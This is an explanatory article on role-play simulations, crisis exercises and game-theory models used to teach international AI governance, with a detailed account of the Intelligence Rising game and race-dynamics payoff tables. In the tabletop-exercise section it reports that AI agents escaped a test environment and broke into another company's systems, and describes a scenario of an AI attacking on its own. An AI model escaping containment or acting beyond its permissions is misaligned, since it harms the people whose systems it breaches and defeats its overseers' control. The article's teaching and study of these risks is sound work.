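# Simulations, strategy games and crisis exercises for teaching international AI governance

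## What kinds of exercise are used to teach international AI governance?

International AI governance covers the laws, agreements, export controls and informal understandings that governments and companies use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Universities, student societies and research groups teach it partly through role-play. Students play a president, a chief executive or a UN official and decide how to respond to a problem while other students pursue their own goals.

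In April 2025, faculty members at the Georgia Institute of Technology piloted a half-day crisis simulation designed by the university's AI Safety Initiative and Model United Nations club. They represented governments, organisations and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had to coordinate a response to invented press releases and intelligence reports. According to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, one document was a preliminary World Health Organization report about AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which disrupted the simulated world economy. The simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, had not expected this. Meanwhile, OpenAI's player used rising tension over Taiwan to push for military contracts. The closing discussion covered how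 profit motives might distort information and speed up an arms race.

### Three kinds of exercise

Organisers use "simulation", "game" and "tabletop exercise" almost interchangeably, so it is hard to tell from an exercise's name what the players do. Exercises are easier to tell apart by what the players have to produce.

In a negotiation simulation, students represent countries or organisations and try to agree on a text, such as a treaty, a declaration or a set of amendments. Preparation can take far longer than the negotiation itself. EUT+, an alliance of European technical universities, gave its students several months of online seminars before a week in Troyes, France, in July 2026, where they were to play the political groups of the European Parliament and negotiate over the EU's AI Act (EUT+, *Learning democracy through technology*). Students in Simuvaction on AI do research and write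 a position paper before three days of negotiation in Versailles (Obvia, *Simuvaction on AI 2026*). The result depends on a voting rule that everyone knows beforehand. In the *Teaching Roundtable on Games and Simulations in IR* (Kesgin, Feher and colleagues, 2021), Zoltan Feher and Frank Sobchak describe a mock climate summit they ran in three and a half hours at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A proposal passed only if most states voted for it and its supporters together produced at least half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

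In a scenario game, which has no central text, players run AI companies and governments over several turns. They decide what to research, what to release, whom to regulate and whether to honour a deal, and their choices shape an imagined future of AI development. The best-known example is Intelligence Rising, which usually has four teams playing governments and companies and lasts four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that its developers had worked hard on a shorter version but "it just doesn't work", although a cut-down game of about three hours exists. Scenario games differ most in who or what decides the outcome of the players' moves.

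In a tabletop exercise, players talk through their response to an emergency scenario written by the organisers, often all on the same side. At the Sanford Cyber Cup in October 2026, about 50 students at Duke University, in 15 teams, acted as policy staff briefing a simulated US National Security Council on an AI-related cyberattack. Sanford School of Public Policy's *Sanford Cyber Cup Students Confront an AI That Attacked on Its Own* (2026) describes a format of ten minutes of briefing, a one-page memo and ten minutes of questions, with finalists also given a packet of new material and 15 minutes to absorb it. A panel of judges scored the advice, and nobody had to work out what would have happened if the council had followed it. The scenario was fictional, though that summer AI agents developed by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI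 company.

A tabletop exercise does not require technical knowledge. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) is meant for "guided discussion, not technical problem‑solving". Its scenarios fall outside international governance, however, because they concern problems within a single organisation, such as unclear accountability or a risky supplier.

These kinds of exercise overlap. Players in scenario games spend much of their time negotiating, and the Georgia Tech exercise, which counts as a tabletop exercise because its emergencies were scripted, also set rival powers against each other.

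### How a session works

The facilitator presents the situation, plays the rest of the world and keeps time. One person can do this for a small group. For a whole class, Feher and Sobchak recommend a "control cell", normally the professor and one or two teaching assistants, who keep the script of events, carry messages between rooms and make sure students stay in role.

Games are usually played in turns. Each turn is one round of decisions and represents a fixed period of imagined time, such as two years in Intelligence Rising or about six months in a game that Contrary Research wrote for a retreat. Some crisis exercises have no turns. Feher and Sobchak's Cuban Missile Crisis exercise for about 40 cadets at the US Military Academy ran without pause for 55 minutes, and a leader who travelled to meet the other side was out of contact while events continued. In their three-hour exercise for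 80 MIT students, about an invented collision in the South China Sea, they stopped the clock between phases so that the control cell could work out the results of the students' plans.

During play, the facilitator hands out injects, which are pieces of new information such as a news report or an intelligence memo. A good series of injects starts ambiguously. In the exercise outlined in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), players see an unclear trigger and some early criticism well before they receive apparent confirmation and come under pressure to react. Feher and Sobchak give each inject only to the player who would plausibly receive it, so intercepted messages go to the intelligence chief and diplomatic cables go to the foreign minister. Some of the intelligence is false. Students have to find out what their own colleagues know before they can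 settle on a policy.

Many roles also come with private instructions, which set out goals and limits that only the players in that role can read. At Queen's University, students receive confidential roles, prepare a strategy, negotiate with classmates and then discuss what happened. Such secrets create much of the conflict. In the South China Sea exercise, every party had something to hide: the cargo ship had missed its inspection, the Chinese military had concealed that the cargo was toxic, and the American destroyer had lost power at the critical moment.

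Adjudication means deciding what results from players' actions. It can rest on judgement, rules, dice or a mixture. In Contrary Research's game, an AI system adjudicates, processing all five teams' moves together and narrating the outcome.

In the debrief after play, players learn what was hidden from them and examine what happened and why. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, report on an early form of Intelligence Rising. In its debrief, they ask players to judge how well their role met its goals, name developments that surprised them, and record any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings. They ask for disagreements because the facilitator has blind spots too. A player who hears only the facilitator's account of why a treaty collapsed cannot tell whether it would have collapsed under a different facilitator.

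### Free play and fixed rules

The early version that Avin and colleagues describe was almost entirely free-form. Players picked their own roles and could attempt anything within the time available, and the facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes using a random number generator. The one general instruction on realism was that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. Groups of 3 to 70 people played in more than 30 events, and a single game might cover espionage, unemployment, surveillance and the hardware supply chain.

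Open-ended games differ each time they are played, so patterns are hard to find, and the quality of a session depends on how much the facilitator knows about AI. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* later fixed the roles, each role's powers and resources, and the method for resolving actions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge credits the change with more consistent sessions that a wider range of people could join and less expert facilitators could run. Feher and Sobchak similarly found it more effective to offer students a menu of possible moves than to have them invent their own, though they report that freer play had also worked in the right circumstances.

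Neither fixed rules nor free play is neutral, because someone has to decide which actions are possible and how likely they are to succeed. The designer decides this in advance when writing fixed rules, while the facilitator decides it during free play. Fixed rules at least have the advantage that students can read and dispute them.

### Where the exercises come from

Armies debated earlier whether fixed rules or an umpire should decide what happens in a game. Avin and colleagues trace serious role-play to the war games that Prussia developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy without risking troops. The version that the Prussian army adopted in the 1820s used dice and printed tables to settle combat. By the 1870s, a group of officers found the tables too slow and let an experienced umpire decide instead. Intelligence Rising changed in the opposite direction. The British army adopted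 war games in the late 19th century.

During the Cold War, players began to take the role of governments instead of generals. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, an American think tank, ran political games in which specialists on each country played its government, while referees ruled on implausible moves and introduced outside events. Scholars at MIT and elsewhere soon adapted these games for research and teaching.

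Negotiation simulations have a separate origin. American students held model assemblies of the League of Nations in the 1920s, and after 1945 these became Model United Nations, in which each delegation argues a country's position and drafts resolutions. In the Georgia Tech exercise, Model UN students helped build a crisis game, combining the two traditions.

University courses have continued to use the crisis format since then. SIMULEX, at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has run for decades with a new scenario each year and now involves nearly a hundred participants, including military officers on a year's study leave.

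### Who runs them, and what for

Today the organisers include lecturers, student societies, university networks, think tanks and charities. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen Intelligence Rising since 2022. The team behind AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, supplies facilitators for a role-play based on the forecast. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of that role-play.

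Some of these exercises have purposes other than teaching. RAND is running a series called Day After AGI, in which participants play a cabinet-level committee, to learn how the US government should respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. At a July 2026 meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, Bath Spa University presented a simulation for trying out treaties and policies before anyone adopts them, under the title *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026). Other organisers hope to use their exercises for forecasting.

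What counts as a good session depends on the exercise's purpose. In the MIT climate summit, students reached a global agreement over the opposition of some larger states, and their instructors remarked that the students cared deeply about the issue. The session succeeded as a lesson in building a coalition, but it is almost worthless as a forecast of what real governments would sign, because the students' own convictions probably helped the agreement pass.

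There is some evidence that role-play can predict decisions in real conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions than people, including experts, who only tried to imagine the other side's view. Those predictions could be compared with real outcomes, which is not yet possible for a game whose scenario ends in 2035. Feher and Sobchak say that SIMULEX predicted the fall of the Berlin Wall the weekend before it happened, but one correct prediction in decades of annual exercises is weak evidence for the method. Teachers do not need a game to predict accurately, as long as students do not leave believing that it showed them what will happen.

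### The situation players start from

Most current exercises open in something like the real world of late 2026, and a player needs only a rough map of it.

Few companies can build the most capable AI models. Most of them are American, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are trying to catch up. Six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI generally, and students will often see it in American documents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" and that relies on the companies to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord creates no laws, though it leaves room for future ones. The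 companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The main rivalry is between the United States and China, and its main instrument is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Very few suppliers make the most advanced AI chips, so a government that controls their sale can slow a competitor. The US government licenses Nvidia's exports to China and allows nothing better than the H200, a second-tier chip. In November 2026 it moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built its own chip industry, which he judged to be "probably many years behind". A student playing China could dispute this American estimate.

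ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that a September summit between China and the US produced a plan for a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not describe how either side's compliance would be checked.

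There are few binding international rules on AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, applies to companies that supply AI in Europe, wherever they are based. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature the same year, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The United States opposes anything broader. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as part of the American message to the other governments at the summit. The student who plays the EU therefore has the strongest law of any player, but none of the six companies that signed the accord is European.

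## What are the exercises meant to teach about racing and cooperation?

The central idea in most of these exercises is that rivals can end up in a dangerous race that none of them wants. Developers or states become less cautious because each fears that the other will get ahead, a pressure known as race dynamics. The idea has a very short version in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

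### Two developers and two choices

Suppose two AI developers must each choose whether to slow down for safety work or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows each developer's score for every combination of choices, and higher scores are better.

| What the developers do | If a lone racer gets 5 | If a lone racer gets 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
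| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the case where a lone racer gets 5, a developer that expects its rival to slow down gets 4 by slowing down and 5 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 4 by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or hostile. Talking beforehand doesn't help much, because a promise to slow down doesn't change the scores.

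If a lone racer gets only 3, a developer does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival slows down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Slowing down is at least as good when q is 0.5 or more, so cooperation holds if each developer thinks the other is at least that likely to slow down. In this version, a reputation for keeping promises can change the result.

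An agreement can also sustain cooperation when a lone racer gets 5, provided it includes verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is keeping it. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, after which both developers race and get 1, then cheating is worth 5(1 − p) + p, while keeping the agreement is worth 4. Keeping it is at least as good as cheating when p is at least 0.25, so inspectors need to catch only one cheat in four.

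That threshold assumes each developer is sure the other will comply. If a developer thinks its rival is only 50% likely to comply, it needs inspectors who catch at least 40% of cheats, because it gets 0 whenever it complies and the rival cheats undetected. If it is certain the rival will cheat, only perfect detection makes complying worthwhile. Verification reduces how much trust an agreement needs, but some trust is still necessary.

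### What the numbers leave out

All of these scores are invented, and changing them changes the lesson. Much of the real dispute over slowing down AI is about which column of the table is closer to the truth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China", which is an argument for the column with the 5.

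Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, an estimate from surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe harms both states. If the states see that harm as small compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they see it as larger, each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will exploit it. If they see it as large enough, both pause. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain.

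A state with a clear lead may prefer to pause while the state behind it races, hoping to overtake a cautious leader. A table with equal players cannot produce this result. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI, and they cite polls and open letters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since their model depends on how governments judge the harm from uncontrolled AI. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

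The table also covers a single decision, whereas real developers watch each other for years. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

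The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous choice, with players more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns come from analyses the researchers added after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some of them. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one developer's carelessness endangers everyone.

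### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which has more than two teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

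A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the cut also adds danger in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added danger balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if this is above 1. Each additional team makes everyone less careful, because a team that will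 probably lose has less reason to protect the value of a win.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when e is 1 and µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one that is 1 ahead takes all of them.

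There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

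This result and the argument for verification both concern what rivals learn about each other, but they conflict less than they seem to because they involve different facts. Inspectors need to find out whether a rival is keeping its promises, while the danger in the model comes from knowing how close a rival is. In practice it may be hard to reveal one without the other, since a record of a rival's compute use would give information about both. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

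The model also simplifies by having each team set its safety level only once, giving everything to one winner, and leaving out governments.

### The other intended lessons

Scenario games include governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the lessons that three facilitators of Intelligence Rising drew from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. All three also helped design the game, so their list is a better guide to what the game is meant to teach than to how the world works.

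One lesson is that governments know less than companies. Teams in Intelligence Rising can keep their research secret, in which case the facilitator tells the result only to that team. A student who plays a government may therefore be negotiating over a technology that a company has already surpassed. The facilitators conclude that real governments need legal powers to make companies disclose information, and their own technical staff to interpret it.

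Rules also lag behind technology. New AI products in the game create "concerns", the designers' term for harmful side effects, which players can use actions to reduce. Unless governments act early, companies create new concerns before anyone has dealt with the old ones. The designers built in this lag deliberately and defend it with historical cases such as social media, which went without regulation for over a decade.

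A student playing the United States also learns that domestic politics limits negotiators. The US team faces an election every two turns, which represent four years. A dice roll decides the result, adjusted for factors such as unrest over unemployment or foreign interference. A new president may drop the last one's agreements, so other teams have to consider how long American commitments will last. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require another roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

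Finally, the exercises are meant to teach that good intentions are not enough, because players who want a safe outcome depend on teams with other goals. When the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether it will comply or defect, which means breaking the agreement to gain an advantage. Defection is easier if the teams put little effort into verification, so players face the same problem as in the table with the inspectors, but without knowing p. Even if every team complies, the facilitator typically still rolls dice to determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

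The games are also meant to show what helps cooperation. Avin and colleagues found in early sessions that agreements came more easily when players started cooperating early and kept extending the arrangement, or when they recognised a common threat such as a major accident. The later facilitators became convinced that rival states also need an assurance that they will keep their independence whoever wins the race. In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, this assurance would lower enmity because losing would be less bad. The facilitators could not say what would stop the winner from breaking it.

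### Why play a game instead of explaining the idea?

Avin and colleagues use five conditions to judge whether a problem suits role-play. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson. Important outcomes should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options open to those parties should be unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two come from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher unconnected with the race model. Large changes should be likely, and the decision makers should be in conflict. International AI governance seems to meet all five. For instance, a few governments and companies react to one another, and nobody has a settled list of what an AI treaty could contain.

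Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, illustrates the reasoning with an American carbon tax, whose effect depends on how oil-exporting countries respond. An analyst cannot infer that response from a market trend. Formal models are good at tracing the consequences of known choices, but they are much less useful when people still disagree about what the choices are, because a modeller has to define them before starting. By this standard, a payoff table is the right tool once the options are "slow down" and "race", and a game becomes useful when players have to work out what slowing down would involve.

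Parson, however, wrote these conditions for participants with real expertise or authority, not for beginners, because the purpose was to combine what the participants knew. In Parson (1996), *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*, 25 officials, academics and people from industry spent three days on the future of climate agreements, and the stated goals excluded teaching negotiation. In another work of the same year, which the blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007) quotes at length, Parson called instructing decision makers through games "a much more problematic enterprise". It works only if the insights built into the game are true, important and lasting, and if the players do not already understand other factors that matter more. Students are less likely than ministers to know about those other factors, so they are less likely to notice when a game leaves them out.

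The usual case for teaching beginners through games rests on experiential learning theory, which the American educational theorist David Kolb set out in 1984. Kolb described learning as a cycle in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea from it and test that idea in a new situation, which gives them another experience. *Simulation games*, a guide for teachers of climate science, describes a similar process in which learners test a hypothesis on a simulation and revise their understanding when the result surprises them. In an AI game, a student might assume that a rival will honour a deal, lose the lead when it doesn't, and ask for inspections next time.

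On this theory, the experience is only part of the lesson, and most of the reflection happens in the debrief. Parson argues that the debrief also matters because a single game is so vivid that players tend to trust its lessons too much, even though it is only one small sample of a very complicated event. In the debrief, players can ask which results came from the problem itself and which came from the game's design or from luck.

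Claims that games teach better than lectures are common, but many rest on the organisers' own judgement. The Intelligence Rising facilitators think that play often conveys the speed and scale of AI-driven change better than abstract discussion, but they call this an impression. Bachofen, Suarez and colleagues, in *Can games help people manage the climate risks they face?*, likewise say that games can speed up learning compared with lectures and slides. Some studies do measure learning. Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2019), for example, report gains in knowledge from a climate simulation, though a gain after playing does not show that a lecture would have done worse.

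A sceptic can reply that the payoff table teaches the main point much faster than a scenario game, since a class could work through both columns in perhaps fifteen minutes. The table is also easier to challenge, because students can see that cooperation depends on whether a lone racer gets 5 or 3 and say which number seems more realistic. In a long game, an unlucky roll or one stubborn player can hide the effect of the incentives, and students may not notice that the designers assumed a race.

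A teacher who only wants to explain the prisoner's dilemma probably doesn't need a longer game. Even the finding that people copy a rival's unsafe choices came from a simple game with two options, and students could repeat something like it in pairs by playing several rounds from a payoff table and comparing scores. The argument for a longer game rests on the lessons about secrecy, slow regulation and domestic politics. A payoff table lists every option and payoff in advance, whereas in a longer game a student playing a government has to decide whether an offer to slow down is sincere without knowing what the other side has already built.

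## How does a game of AI companies and governments work, and what do players do in it?

In Intelligence Rising, players bargain with incomplete knowledge. Its makers have published an early description of the rules, the slides they use to brief players and the facilitators' study of 43 games. Readers can therefore compare what players did with what the rules allowed or rewarded, which makes some of the findings less surprising.

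### From free-form role-play to a set of rules

The game began in July 2017 as a role-play between Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER, this first role-play "did not end well". Avin spent the next two years developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher as an open-ended role-play.

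Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of one of these early games, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content thanks to a universal basic income and other social services. The *New York Times* had confirmed that somebody had developed AGI, and its sources' estimates of the chance that the system was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was about to found a small city on Mars. Even exact figures such as the unemployment rate rested on the facilitator's judgement.

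A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first structured version of the game, which Avin and colleagues described in 2020. It had eight players in four pairs. One pair played the president and defence chief of the United States, and another played their Chinese counterparts. The third pair played the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Alphabet, which owns Google, and the fourth played the same roles at Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

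Dice rolls now determined whether research succeeded. Each organisation had a limited supply of AI "talent", meaning researchers, and rolled one die for every unit of talent it assigned to a project. The designers limited the supply because they wanted players to compete for it. They also added a technology tree, a chart showing which technologies a team must develop before starting on others, and a measure called "world chaos" for the instability that AI causes.

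The number of research options grew quickly and overwhelmed some players. They picked at random, settled for the first option that seemed good enough, or aimed at one distant technology and ignored the rest. Avin and colleagues thought this was partly a fault of the rules, but suspected that real decision makers would have similar trouble if AI began to speed up its own development.

The pandemic then moved the game online, and testing began in April 2020, mainly on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. The designers cut the technology tree to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They also wrote formal conditions for winning and losing and added the "concerns" that arise from new AI products. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players viewing the cards on laptops or phones. Facilitators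 found these players more engaged and inventive, but saw no direct effect on how the stories developed.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research about governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study, so the patterns they report come from games without it. A class that books a session today may play a somewhat different game.

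Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, had an income of about £306,500 in the year to April 2025, up from about £231,700 in the accounts ending in April 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*. The charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) shows that the earlier accounts cover 18 months, so its annual income grew by more than the two totals suggest.

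### What a team has, and how it wins

Each team has scores for four resources. Hard power is for military action. Soft power is for shaping opinion, attracting researchers, influencing events and passing laws. Cyber power is for hacking other teams and defending against them. Budget pays for staff and can strengthen the other scores.

Each team also has AI talent, which it can increase through research. In Intelligence Rising's slides for briefing players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team that develops the "General Language Model" technology gains a point of talent. It can then develop the product "Prompt Continuation", which adds a point of budget, or the capability "Automated Propaganda", which adds a point of soft power. Early research therefore gives a team more to spend on later research, and a team that holds back out of caution gives up that growth.

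The tree has four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, the most advanced in the game, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It can be either AGI, which in the game means a single system that acts on its own to pursue goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together can do most kinds of work.

A team wins by holding a 3-point lead over the next-highest team in any of the four resources for a full turn, or by developing radically transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if any team develops such AI without adequate safety measures, or if global stability, a score out of 10 that starts at 7, falls to 0.

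Under the briefing, a team cannot win just by keeping the world peaceful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. A player who would rather see a rival win than risk catastrophe can act on that preference, but does not win by doing so.

The designers also chose the teams based on how early sessions played. They tried other roles and found that players with no advanced research of their own, and no direct authority over those who had it, could do little and rarely changed the outcome. That may be a fair picture of the present balance of power, but it also means that a student from a smaller country will probably not be able to play as that country.

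### One turn, step by step

Each two-year turn takes about half an hour to play, and a game usually has four to six of them. A turn runs in this order:

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world.
2. Team members plan together and negotiate with other teams. Anyone can promise anything.
3. Each team commits to two policy actions and assigns all its talent to research, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may keep its research and one of its actions secret.
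4. The facilitator resolves everybody's moves at the same time, rolling six-sided dice. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success.
5. The facilitator announces the results of public moves and tells each team privately how its secret moves went.

A team may invent almost any policy action but can take only two per turn. The designers set this limit to make attention scarce. A government facing an election, a rival's military build-up and a wave of AI-written disinformation has to leave one of them unaddressed for two years.

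Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that it is the second turn, stability has slipped to 6, and the teams have these scores:

| Team | Hard power | Soft power | Cyber power | Budget | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Alphabet | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tencent | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Three more assumptions simplify the arithmetic. A team rolls one die for each point it commits, an ordinary move needs only one success, and a theft works if the thief rolls more successes than the target. Each die succeeds one time in three, so a team that rolls n dice gets at least one success with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. That is 56% for two dice, 70% for three, 80% for four and 87% for five.

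Alphabet publicly puts three units of talent into Prompt Continuation, which has a 70% chance of working. It secretly puts the other two into the next language technology, which has a 56% chance.

The United States has an election at the end of this turn. Its players use soft power to promote a jobs programme and spend budget to bring in foreign researchers. Each action has an 87% chance of success.

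China publicly spends budget on a national cyber programme that has an 80% chance of adding a point of cyber power. In secret, it uses its 6 points of cyber power to try to steal Alphabet's research. Alphabet defends alone with three dice, so the theft has a 63% chance of success. If the United States had used an action to pool its cyber power with Alphabet's, the defenders would have rolled seven dice and the chance would have dropped to 31%. But the American players would have had to give up the jobs programme or the new researchers before they knew anyone was planning an attack.

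Suppose every move succeeds. Everyone learns that Alphabet has a new product and that China's cyber power is now 7, 3 more than the American score. If that gap lasts through the third turn, China wins. The product has also created a concern, such as a flood of automated disinformation, and because no team has dealt with it, the facilitator lowers stability to 5. Only the Chinese players know about the theft. The American team, possibly under a new president, has two actions to close the cyber gap, curb the disinformation and work out whether Alphabet is still ahead.

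A group can play without dice or a tree. One player wrote up a simplified version, *agi development role playing game*, for 8 to 20 people, with five rounds that each cover three years. It adds a team of AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Each team has secret goals, resources and weaknesses, and may take one private and two public actions per round. The organisers write five to eight new scenarios for every round in response to what the teams did. This version is easier to set up than the full game, but the organisers again decide how fast AI progresses, as they did in 2017.

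### Who played, and how the facilitators gathered their findings

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, a community with a strong interest in risks from AI. In the other 38, an existing group arranged to play:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
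| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or other non-profit | 7 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Students were a substantial but narrow part of the audience. All seven university courses were in the UK and paid for their sessions, while three of the six student groups played for free. Across the whole study, 21 games took place in the UK, 7 in the United States and 8 entirely online. Singapore was the only location outside Europe and North America.

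Most groups had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Only about four games had no players from either group. The facilitators believe this expertise made the play more realistic, but it also means the study provides little evidence about how a class of beginners would behave.

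Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recording the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as agreements, espionage and military threats, by how prominent they had been. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He reminded each of the three facilitators of the forms from their own sessions and asked them all what decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Each facilitator listed their answers alone. The three then met, grouped the answers and agreed on a label for each group.

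Because the facilitators wrote their lists separately, one person's memory was less likely to dominate the result. However, they had been exchanging lessons for years, so three similar answers are not three independent observations, and most of the games had no form to check a memory against. The study also reports most patterns in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", so readers cannot tell whether something happened in 15 games or 30.

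### Spying and taking sides

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Governments stole most often, but companies did too, and players also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the side that was behind in research could steal what it lacked. Victims often found out only near the end that a competitor had stolen several turns of their work.

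Teams also formed blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and Tencent, or Baidu in some games, usually acted almost as one player. They sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies generally sided with their government too, but asked for something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, an American company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources.

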